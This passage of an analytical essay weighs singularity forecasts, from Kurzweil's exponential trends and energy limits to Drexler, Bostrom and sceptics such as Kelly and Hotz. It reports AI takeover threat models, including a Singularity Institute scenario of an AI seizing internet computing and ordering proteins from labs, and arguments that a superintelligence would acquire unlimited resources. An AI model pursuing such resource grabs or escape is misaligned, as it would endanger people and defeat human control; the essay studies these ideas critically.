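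Kurzweil assumes that a trend he had traced through one century will continue through three more. He calls this assumption conservative because he expects growth to speed up. But even a small slowdown has a large effect over such a long period. In 2024 he put the doubling time of computing per dollar at about sixteen months. At that rate, computing per dollar grows 181-fold per decade instead of a thousandfold, and growth by a factor of 10⁹⁰ takes about 400 years. Total computing capacity can grow faster than computing per dollar while people keep spending more on computers, but that spending can't outgrow the rest of the economy for centuries.

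The calculation also requires a way around the speed of light. In 300 years, a civilization expanding at light speed would reach only stars within 300 light years, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across. Kurzweil acknowledges that the expansion will be slow if light speed is a real barrier, and he calls shortcuts such as wormholes a conjecture. His forecast for the whole universe therefore depends on new physics, and data about computers can't show whether that physics exists.

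### Is the trend a law?

Kurzweil's strongest evidence is a graph of the computing power that a dollar has bought since 1939, corrected for inflation. On a scale where each step up means ten times more, the points, which represent real machines, fall close to a straight line. Others have found much the same. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who is sceptical of the singularity, calculated in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014.

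The usual objection is that technologies follow S-curves. A new technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears some limit. The standard formula for such a curve is

x = E / (1 + E/L)

Here E is a quantity growing exponentially and L is the limit. While E is small compared with L, x and E are nearly equal. At one per cent of the limit, the S-curve lies only about one per cent below the exponential, which is less than the scatter in most historical data. When the S-curve is halfway to its limit, the exponential forecast is twice the S-curve's value. Past data can therefore fit an exponential well but contain almost no information about where growth will stop.

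Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one reaches its limit, another takes over. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by then radios already used transistors. He counts five successive technologies in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expected molecular computing to be the sixth.

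Events since 2005 have partly supported Kurzweil. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), the Australian economist John Quiggin noted that the chip industry's plans covered only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain in computing power. By Kurzweil's count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote his 2024 book as it had in 2005. Molecular computing contributed nothing to that gain. Much of it came from silicon chips that do thousands of simple calculations at the same time.

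The same number is also lower than Kurzweil's earlier claims implied. In 2005, he wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year and that the growth rate was itself rising. Eighteen yearly doublings would have given a 262,000-fold improvement, 23 times more than he reports. His estimate of the doubling time rose from less than a year in 2002 to about a year in 2005 and sixteen months in 2024. Growth remained exponential, but without the rising growth rate, or double exponential, on which the 2099 figure depends.

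Not every exponential trend is followed by another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil sees exponential curves "everywhere he looks", including in economic output, the resolution of brain scans and the number of mobile phones. Mobile phone sales can't grow exponentially for long after everyone owns one.

### The chosen milestones

Kurzweil uses a different kind of graph for technical change in general. He lists major events such as the origin of life, the first mammals, agriculture, printing and the personal computer, and plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, while 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points again fall near a straight line. To answer the charge that he had picked events to suit his thesis,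 he combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan, and found the same line.

The method would produce something like this line even without any acceleration. The wait between one event and the next can't be longer than the time since the earlier one, because the next event has already happened, so half of the graph must be empty. People also remember the recent past in more detail. Suppose a historian names one great event from about a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to ten. Each wait is then nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, and the points form a straight line. Using lists from fifteen authors doesn't remove this effect if they all live in the same century.

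Theodore Modis, a physicist, had merged many such lists into 28 "canonical milestones", and Kurzweil reprinted the resulting graph. But in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones and preferred the S-curve, which implies that the rate of change has already peaked and will decline. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that natural processes don't follow exponentials indefinitely and that Kurzweil had mistaken the first half of an S-curve for the whole.

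Modis's forecast has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, since it depends on the same subjective list and on a limit that can't be determined from the data. The two forecasts are opposite but fit the same points, so those points are not good evidence for either.

### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for MIT's Technology Review in October 2011. They were willing to suppose that hardware would keep improving, but they had doubts about software, which they thought would need a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They argued that this understanding becomes harder to gain as it advances, because each discovery about the brain uncovers further detail and requires more specialised theories. They called this the "complexity brake". Faster computers do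 not remove it, and scientific insight has never advanced at a regular exponential rate.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had overestimated how complex the brain's design is. He had made the core of this argument in 2002. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, much of it repeated, and he estimated that it would compress to about 23 million bytes, less than a word processor program takes up. The brain contains millions of times more information than the genome, so most of its detail must come from a simple plan, random wiring and learning.

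His argument limits the length of the plan for the brain, but a short plan can still be hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have studied their consequences for centuries. A genome also does nothing without a cell to read it. Kurzweil has shown that the brain's design is finite, but not how long it would take to work out, which was Allen and Greaves's question.

Neither side foresaw how AI would improve. In 2005, Kurzweil expected that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the human brain works, but they still don't. In 2024 a large collaboration published the full wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in the human brain. AI advanced anyway, because engineers trained large neural networks on data without first explaining how people think.

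Kurzweil's 2024 book explains why this worked. Early AI researchers wrote rules by hand, and each new rule could interact badly with any combination of the others. With n rules there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 31 for five rules and 1,023 for ten. At some point, fixing one error introduced more than one new error. Networks that learn from examples avoid this, because nobody writes the rules. So complexity did stop one approach to AI, as Allen and Greaves might have expected. Kurzweil might have expected what happened next, which was that another approach replaced it. The complexity brake may still apply to sciences in which progress depends on slow experiments.

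### Does cheap computing speed up everything else?

A planet-sized project requires mines, factories and launchers as well as computers. Kurzweil assumes that the growth of information technology will spread to all of these. Quiggin doubted this because the movement of physical objects had hardly improved, even though he could download shelves of books in minutes. His copy of *The Singularity Is Near* took six weeks to arrive by post from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship.

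In Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), Quiggin worked out when rapid growth in computing would spread to the whole economy. It depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more computing people buy when the price falls. Suppose the price drops to a tenth. If the elasticity is 1.5, people buy about 32 times as much and spend about three times as much in total, so computing takes up a growing share of the economy and pulls the overall growth rate up towards its own. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only about three times as much and spend about a third of what they did. Computing then becomes a small part of the economy, however good it gets, and overall growth depends on everything else.

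Nordhaus built a growth model around this idea and added the supply side. He showed that unlimited growth is possible only if producers can readily substitute information for other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. Easy substitution by consumers can raise growth but can't make it unlimited.

He tested consumer demand with American data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. If the economy were heading for a singularity by this route, the categories whose prices fell fastest should have taken a rising share of spending, but their share generally fell. From all his tests, including those on production, he concluded that the singularity is "not near".

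These tests measure the economy of the past. Nordhaus's draft dates from January 2017, before companies could use AI systems to write software or answer customers. If machines come to do most of workers' tasks, producers will find it much easier to substitute computing for labour, and the old elasticities will be a poor guide. It would not necessarily become easier to substitute computing for copper or electricity, which a project like dismantling Mercury would need in enormous quantities.

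### When growth meets its energy limits

In Kurzweil's favourite parable, lily pads double every few days and cover a lake while its owner is on holiday, but they can't spread past the shore. Kurzweil recognises that the exponential growth he predicts must also end, and he expects this to happen when intelligence has used all the matter and energy within reach. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Robert Nachtrieb of MIT's business school and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin calculated how soon growing energy demand would reach such limits.

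Their method needs one formula. If demand grows at a steady rate r, the time until it reaches a limit is

t = k / r, where k = ln(limit / present demand)

Because of the logarithm, ln, even enormous limits give small values of k. The Sun's output is about 2 × 10¹³ times humanity's present energy use, but its k is only 30.6. Fuels get used up, so their k comes from a similar formula for total consumption. The table gives the resulting times in years, calculated from the coefficients Nachtrieb and Smith report.

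| Limit | 1% growth | 3% growth | 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of all sunlight that reaches Earth | 910 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100°C | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
| All fusion fuel (deuterium) in the oceans is gone | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| Use of the Sun's entire output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion would have to exceed light speed | 4,360 | 1,343 | 237 |

For the last limit, Nachtrieb and Smith use a k of about 50 in their discussion, which would mean 333 years at 15 per cent growth. They calculate a coefficient of 35.5 for that growth rate, which gives the 237 years in the table.

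The row on fusion fuel best shows the effect of exponential growth. The deuterium in the oceans would last about 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but only 147 years if use grew by 15 per cent a year. At that growth rate, people could not burn it all on Earth, because the waste heat would boil the oceans first.

Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15 per cent from the recent growth of AI's electricity use. Applying this rate to all energy demand from the first day is unrealistic, because AI used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. But starting from AI's own consumption would delay each of the energy dates at that rate by only roughly 40 years. The more important question is whether anything can grow by 15 per cent a year for two centuries. Nachtrieb and Smith list several reasons why AI's energy use might not, including electricity prices and more efficient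 hardware.

The same formula is a good test of Kurzweil's growth rate. A thousandfold gain per decade is a continuous growth rate of 69 per cent a year. If all of that growth came from using more energy, with no gains in computer efficiency, humanity would need the Sun's whole output in about 44 years. Nearly all of the growth Kurzweil expects must therefore come from growing "in", which physics also limits.

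Growing "out" runs into the speed of light surprisingly early. A civilization that gathers energy from every star in a sphere needs the sphere's volume to grow at the rate r, so its radius X must grow at a third of that rate. The edge then moves at a speed of rX/3, which reaches the speed of light when

X = 3c / r

Here c is the speed of light. At 15 per cent growth, X is 20 light years. At Kurzweil's rate of a thousandfold per decade, it is 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest star system. A civilization could still expand beyond that radius, but its volume could grow no faster than the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth, so the law of accelerating returns could not describe the sixth epoch unless somebody found a way to exceed the speed of light.

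### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil has been making predictions with specific dates for nearly forty years, so his are easier to check than those of most writers on the future. He told an audience in 2002 that his forecasts from the 1980s "weren't perfect, but were a pretty good road map". One of them was that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

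In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what the world would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. He graded his 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of the 147 predictions, he counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, a success rate of 86 per cent, and three as wrong.

Independent graders have been harsher. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009, and they judged about as many right as wrong. Armstrong thought that was good for ten-year forecasts. In 2020 he reported on the predictions for 2019, which he had split into 105 statements and sent to a new group of volunteers. The 34 who replied made about 3,000 judgements, and in more than half of them they rated the prediction plainly false. Kurzweil had said that people underestimate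 change over long periods because they ignore exponential growth. If that were the main source of error, his 20-year forecasts ought to have been more accurate than his ten-year ones.

Kurzweil's computing forecasts were mostly right about the direction but too early. In his 1999 book, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain in 2019, at about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps). A graphics card that sold for roughly that price in 2019 performed about 1.4 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, some 1,400 times fewer. At one doubling every sixteen months, that is a delay of about 14 years. The gap is smaller if one includes the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. His forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. In 2005 he expected them to have enough capacity to imitate a brain by 2010, and they reached his lower estimate of that capacity, 10¹⁶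 cps, in 2011.

Kurzweil has been more impressive on AI itself. In 1999 many observers thought that no machine would ever pass the Turing test, and as late as 2018 AI experts in a survey gave a combined forecast of about 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. Kurzweil recalls in his 2024 book that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, estimated that machines were at least two decades from describing the content of an image. The next month, Google demonstrated a system that could do it.

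In October 2026, Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Vinge's window, which closes in 2030, could both still prove right. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test with five-minute conversations in 2025, though Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has much harder rules. Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research work, up from under 1 per cent in February. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), the agents did all the engineering and the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results. Forecasts differed by decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, The Decoder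 reported in May 2026. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and a fully general one in October 2032, according to its list of questions in July. Quiggin's subtitle that October was "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a more demanding definition and gave a median of 2050 among experts who assumed that such AI would arrive this century.

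Kurzweil's forecasts about nanotechnology have been much less accurate, and they are more relevant to claims about remaking matter. In the 1999 book, he predicted that manufacturers would have begun using nanoengineered machines by 2019. In the 2003 interview, he expected efficient computing with three-dimensional molecular structures "in about twelve years", or around 2015. Chipmakers did begin building in three dimensions at about that time, but by stacking layers of ordinary silicon circuits. In 2005, he wrote that machines of the 2020s would be able to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. With a little over three years of the decade left, no laboratory has a prototype of such a machine.

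Quiggin warned in 2005 that the word "nanotechnology" hid the lack of progress, because engineers also used it for conventional chips with very small features. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil places "maturing nanotechnology" in the 2030s. He has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999, but his date for the machines that would rearrange matter is now about a decade later than it was.

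## The view that known physics already permits it

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on trends continuing. Other writers argue from physical law, so a missed date weakens their arguments less. The main ones are Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Yudkowsky with his colleague Nate Soares. They hold that known physics is enough to show that something could remake matter on a very large scale, even without a theory of what superintelligence is like.

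### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. Its designs lead to knowledge of what future tools could make, whereas ordinary engineering designs lead to products. The designer uses only known physics and leaves generous safety margins, because nobody can build and test the design. Drexler describes his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law" in a passage that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*.

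His standard example, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), is spaceflight. In the early twentieth century nobody could manufacture a large rocket. But physicists understood rocket propulsion, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the key formula in 1903:

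Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed a rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass when it starts burning fuel and m₁ is its mass when it stops. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 3 kilometres per second. The rocket must therefore start with 23 times its final mass, which leaves 4.4 per cent of the starting mass for everything except propellant. If the tanks and engines take up 8 per cent, the rocket can't reach orbit.

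If the rocket is instead split into two stages that each supply half the speed, each stage finishes its burn with 21 per cent of its starting mass. Dropping the tanks and engines, which make up 8 per cent of the starting mass, leaves about 13 per cent. Two such stages deliver 1.7 per cent of the launch mass to orbit, or 1.7 tonnes from a 100-tonne rocket. This calculation needs only a table of logarithms and could have been done decades before Sputnik flew in 1957.

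A calculation like this sets a lower bound on what is possible, and better designs may do more. Showing that one design fails proves much less, since the single-stage rocket in the example fails but spaceflight is still possible.

The calculation leaves out who will build the rocket, what it will cost and why anyone would pay for it. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a modified nuclear missile, and Tsiolkovsky could not have predicted that from his formula. A review on the website Fourmilab of one of Drexler's books gives the example of a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator. Engineers could almost certainly build one given unlimited money and a few decades, but nobody has paid for it.

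The method also doesn't show how long a technology will take to develop. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense a fuel must be, and for how long, before nuclear fusion yields more energy than it consumes. It took until 2022 for an American laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it, and nobody yet runs a commercial fusion power station. The same uncertainty applies to Drexler's technology. Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions* argues against relying on such technologies because the time needed to reach them "is unknown". Even a sympathetic essay, *Theoretical Applied Science*, blames "false optimism" about near-term assemblers for distracting people from the value of Drexler's work.

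It is also hard to know when to believe such a design. An article on Nanotechnology Now points out that scientists can find a mistake in an engineering calculation, but that scientific practice doesn't let them accept a result nobody has verified. A design can therefore survive criticism for decades and remain unconfirmed. It may still fail because of a problem the designer didn't foresee. Rocket engineers could find some of these problems by flying small rockets long before they could afford large ones. Drexler's designs for molecular machines have had no comparable test, and some critics doubt that analysis alone can replace one.

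### Moravec's robots

Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, based his dates on a trend and his picture of the far future on physics. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. A million nerve fibres leave the eye, each carrying about ten results a second. Computer-vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does work equivalent to a billion instructions per second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec compromised on a factor of 10,000, which gave 10¹³ instructions per second.

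The amount of computing a dollar could buy had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so Moravec concluded that a personal computer would match the brain in about forty years, around 2029. The 2019 graphics card met his standard about ten years early but fell 1,400 times short of Kurzweil's, which was some 2,000 times higher. Hardware forecasts of this kind depend at least as much on the guess about the brain's computing power as on the trend.

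Moravec's predictions about robots were less accurate. He thought cheap computers good enough for a general-purpose robot should be possible by about 2000. The robot would start in factories and later spread to households, where it might clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. The robots that households bought in the 2000s were mostly vacuum cleaners. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted human-level machines in 2040 and machines that surpass people in 2050.

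Moravec gives no dates for what happens to matter. In *The Senses Have No Future* (1997), he describes robots racing outward through space and turning raw material into machinery for further expansion. Behind the frontier, neighbours keep each robot from taking more territory, so to stay competitive it has to make better use of the matter it already owns. It converts inert lumps, and eventually its own limbs, into computing elements. This reverses Kurzweil's order, because the robots expand first and refine their territory afterwards. The wave of refinement eventually catches up with the frontier, and the whole becomes a "bubble of Mind" growing at nearly the speed of light.

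Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, estimated how much such a civilization could hold. He allowed 10¹⁵ bits for a human mind and 10¹⁸ for a person with a body and surroundings, so a city of a million people takes 10²⁴ bits. He counted 10⁵⁶ atoms in the solar system and supposed that every 100 of them could store one bit:

10⁵⁶ ÷ 100 ÷ 10²⁴ = 10³⁰ cities

By his figures, that is a hundred million cities for every star in the visible universe. Moravec called the assumption conservative, since one theoretical limit would allow about a megabyte in a single hydrogen atom. But nearly all the solar system's atoms are in the Sun. The planets contain roughly 10⁵⁴ atoms, enough for 10²⁸ cities, and using the rest would require dismantling the Sun, which is the main source of power. The estimate also covers only storage, not the energy needed to run the cities.

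Moravec's standard of evidence was looser than Drexler's. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of Moravec's *Robot*, Case (2000) describes the book's last chapters as devoted to achievements that the laws of physics "don't explicitly rule out", including time travel. Another is "Higgsinium", a material a trillion times as dense as ordinary matter, made with Higgsinos, particles that nobody has detected. Tsiolkovsky could use a formula and known fuels to show that a rocket would work, whereas the case for Higgsinium rests only on the absence of a disproof. Moravec himself, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, called the available tools for seeing so far ahead "totally inadequate".

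### Bostrom's calculation of wasted starlight

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what is lost while starlight goes unused. He began with another researcher's estimate that 10⁴⁶ potential lives are lost per century of delay, which was based on the rate at which entropy increases. He set it aside because it assumed that a civilization could use all of the order lost as entropy increases, and no known mechanism comes close to doing that. He wanted a lower bound that relied only on technologies "for whose feasibility a strong case has already been made". He calculated it for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

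| | Minds run on computers | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| What each star supports | 10⁴² operations per second | 10¹⁰ people |
| Operations per second for one mind | 10¹⁷ | Not needed |
| Lives at any one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | About 10²⁹ | More than 10¹³ |

The last row follows if each life lasts about a century, which is 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds.

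Bradbury's figure of 10⁴² operations depends on Drexler's molecular computer, so Bostrom's "strong case" rests largely on Drexler's design. But the loss would still exceed 10²³ lives per second with computers as efficient as El Capitan, which performs roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ calculations per joule, about 170,000 times fewer than Bradbury assumed. The more doubtful assumptions are that a computer can have experiences, and that a civilization could reach ten trillion stars and surround each with collectors. The biological version avoids the first assumption but still requires travel to those stars.

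Bostrom was working out what someone with certain values should want, not forecasting that anybody would do this. The argument requires that extra worthwhile lives add to the total good, and that a life a million years from now counts for as much as a life today. A person who holds those values might conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible.

Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources would remain usable for even one billion, raising the probability that people ever use them by one percentage point is worth as much as reaching them ten million years earlier. No realistic delay would be nearly that long. Those who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway have to weigh safety against speed, because people alive today would benefit only if the technology came in time to keep them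 alive. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now often use Bostrom's title for the loss from never expanding into space, although his paper applied it to the loss from expanding late.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described technological maturity as a state in which a civilization's abilities are close to the best feasibly attainable. He conjectured that unless research and development effectively stop, people or their successors will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, and research continues for long enough, somebody will one day be able to build any sound design from exploratory engineering.

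The conjecture is plausible for technologies that require few resources and harder to judge for enormous ones. A civilization could do research for a million years and never run the experiments needed to learn how to dismantle a planet, because each would require too many resources.

### Why an agent might want more matter

The usual explanation of why a superintelligence would want to remake matter on a large scale separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. Very different final goals lead to some of the same instrumental ones. More computers would help a system that aims to cure diseases, and they would also help one that aims to compose symphonies. A system that aims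 only to protect one museum forever could use more energy to guard it and more material to repair it.

In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It turns the solar system into computronium to help with the calculation, taking planets apart only because their material could be used to work on the problem.

Critics object that this assumes a goal without limit. People mostly don't act as if they had one, as Bostrom himself had noticed in 2003. Extra wealth does less and less for a person whose basic needs are met, and he remarked that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people of much more modest means. An engineer could also give a machine a goal it can finish, such as making a million paperclips.

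Bostrom replied that a machine with a finite goal might still work without limit. After making the paperclips, it can't be certain that it counted correctly. If it has no other goal, any further check that reduces the chance of error is worth making, whatever resources the check uses. He added that asking the machine to be only 95 per cent sure may not help, because a plan that uses the whole planet also meets that standard and the goal gives the machine no reason to prefer a smaller one.

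A simple model shows where this reply works. Suppose that after using R units of resources on checking, the machine has a chance of 1/R of having failed. Suppose also that its designers make each unit cost it an amount c, on a scale where success is worth 1. Its score is then

1 − 1/R − cR

and the score is highest when R = 1/√c. If c is one-millionth, the machine stops after 1,000 units. If c is zero, it never stops. An unlimited appetite therefore comes from a goal that treats resources as free, and intelligence alone doesn't produce it. The critics are right that a very capable machine could have modest wants. Bostrom is right that the modesty has to be in the goal, and that a designer who forgets it, or measures the wrong resources, may get a machine that keeps going.

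The argument shows that most goals give a machine some reason to acquire more resources, but the strength of that reason also depends on how hard the next unit is to get and how soon it would help. A machine that can settle its theorem next week on the computers it already has gains nothing from a project that would take a thousand years. Moravec reaches the same result without assuming any particular goal. His robots refine matter because those that don't will lose to their neighbours. His argument does require rivals, as does Hanson's argument from selection.

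### The same premises as a warning

In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need not love or hate people, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He and Soares extended the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Modern AI systems acquire whatever aims their training happens to produce, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these are very unlikely to be the aims the engineers intended. A superintelligence with other aims, they argue, would want matter and energy to pursue them, and keeping people alive and free would rarely be the most efficient use of either.

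They claim to know the outcome but not the route. Their reasoning resembles exploratory engineering because it needs only one workable technology that beats human defences, and they expect a superintelligence to find better ones than people can describe. Like exploratory engineering, it is weak at predicting dates. It also depends on a premise about what training produces, which can't be derived from physics.

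Moravec had expected much the same outcome and was largely content with it. He told *Wired* in 1995, in remarks that Elon University reproduces, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." He regarded the robots as humanity's children and thought people should eventually "bow out". Yudkowsky and Soares think the machines would probably want things of no value to anyone, so the loss would be total. They disagree with Moravec about the machines' aims, but all three expect the machines to be able to use the matter.

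A superintelligence might leave the Earth alone because it would lose little energy by doing so. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and a system could collect nearly all the rest. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a very slight concern for people might therefore be enough to save them. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a small loss is still a loss. He noted that the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune was about $77, and that Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. But Arnault presumably does care a little about some strangers, so the comparison doesn't settle Christiano's question of whether a trained system would have any such concern.

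Soares has added that a system built on Earth would start with the Earth's resources because they are the nearest, and that avoiding them might slow it down. Everyone would die long before it had dismantled the planet, once machines had covered the farmland or their waste heat had made the surface too hot to live on.

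## The view that intelligence is not what holds us back

Drexler, Moravec and Bostrom argue from what physics permits, and they mostly assume that a clever enough mind could turn a sound design into working machinery. Many sceptics accept that such a mind may exist someday, but doubt that thinking is what makes changing matter slow. An engineer developing a new material has to get ingredients, take measurements, work through several failed attempts and use furnaces that take the same time to heat however fast the engineer thinks.

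A simple formula shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a project needs n rounds of experiment, one after another, and that each round takes h days of thinking and L days of building, waiting and measuring. The project then takes

T = n × (h + L)

Faster thought reduces only h, the thinking time in each round. If a team spends 60 days of each round thinking and 40 experimenting, a machine that thought infinitely fast would finish the project in 40% of the time. To go faster still, it would have to reduce the number of rounds, n, or the length of each experiment, L. Sceptics expect n and L to fall slowly, while optimists expect both to fall a long way.

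### Kelly on thinkism

The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). Thinkism is his name for the belief that people or machines can solve any problem by thinking about it cleverly enough. Kelly thought nothing in the universe would prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and that one might well appear by 2045. He imagined it arriving on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said "not much" would happen the next day.

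He was attacking a scenario from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. In it, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, spends a few more hours working out how artificial proteins fold, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories that make such proteins. Two days later, couriers deliver the proteins, which, once mixed, assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

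Kelly objected that existing papers don't contain all the necessary facts. Nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading every one of them. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, because researchers have to wait for the cells' metabolism. An AI could simulate a cell quickly, but somebody would still have to check the simulation against real cells.

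The development of the Covid vaccines supports his view. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Infinitely fast thought would have saved two days of design work out of those eleven months. It might also have shortened the earlier research on similar vaccines that made the two-day design possible.

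Kelly's remark about the collider goes too far, because existing data can contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet should be. Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune within about a degree of that position on the first night he looked. The calculation spared astronomers a search of the whole sky, but it depended on decades of measurements of Uranus, and confirming it still took a telescope.

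Kelly expected a superhuman AI to speed up science and to ask questions no human would ask. He thought people would look back and decide that the singularity had happened without bringing the instant nanotechnology and immortality its believers had promised.

### Hotz on boats and chip factories

Manufacturing adds its own delays even when the science is complete. George Hotz, a programmer who blogs as geohot, described them in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (July 2026). He had once expected a sudden AI takeoff, after reading Yudkowsky. Then his company, comma, began shipping a device about as complicated as a mobile phone, and he found that "reality has lots of finicky details".

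Hotz was responding to *AI 2040*, a scenario with a picture of a data centre in the ocean. He pointed out that anyone can generate such a picture, but a builder has to deal with suppliers who send the wrong part, parts that don't meet their specification, machines that fail after 20 minutes, and chips that warp in the oven that solders them to a board. He asked whether *AI 2040* accounted for barnacles. Shipping from China by boat takes three weeks, and a factory needs three months to make a chip, with people "barely in the loop".

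A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience those three months as 250,000 years, but by the end it would have learned from only one batch of chips.

Hotz's examples are different kinds of limits. The three-week boat trip is more a limit of money than of time, since, as he notes, a company that can't wait can pay for air freight. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps and spends part of its three months in queues, and factories already move urgent batches to the front. A superintelligence could probably shorten the queues, but it would have more trouble reducing the hours that the chemical and heating steps need.

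Like Kelly, Hotz accepts that machines may go very far. He thinks that machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, will probably succeed humanity in the long run, and that they are much better suited to space than we are. But he denies that they will get that far suddenly or by escaping the laws of physics.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on invention and use

The delays continue after a product works. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan presents an argument that he and Sayash Kapoor made in a 2025 essay of the same name. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the products that people build with it, and the spread of those products through society. Large language models are a method, for example, and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals use such editors to make simple apps before society reorganises itself around what the technology makes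 possible. Each stage has its own pace, and a better test score for a model doesn't show that a product based on it is useful.

Narayanan also argues that AI increasingly has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did. A robot car won a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, but Waymo did not open fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix until 2020. According to Prospect's account of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, the cars took longer than people expected because so many unusual situations arise on real roads. Prospect also reports that AI systems tried in hospitals, including some meant to predict sepsis, often failed in use. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform most fields.

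*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends this view to machines that improve themselves. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in institutions and the physical world, so the system can't remove them just by becoming more capable. The guide adds that many of these limits *should* lie outside the system, because people can then decide what it may do.

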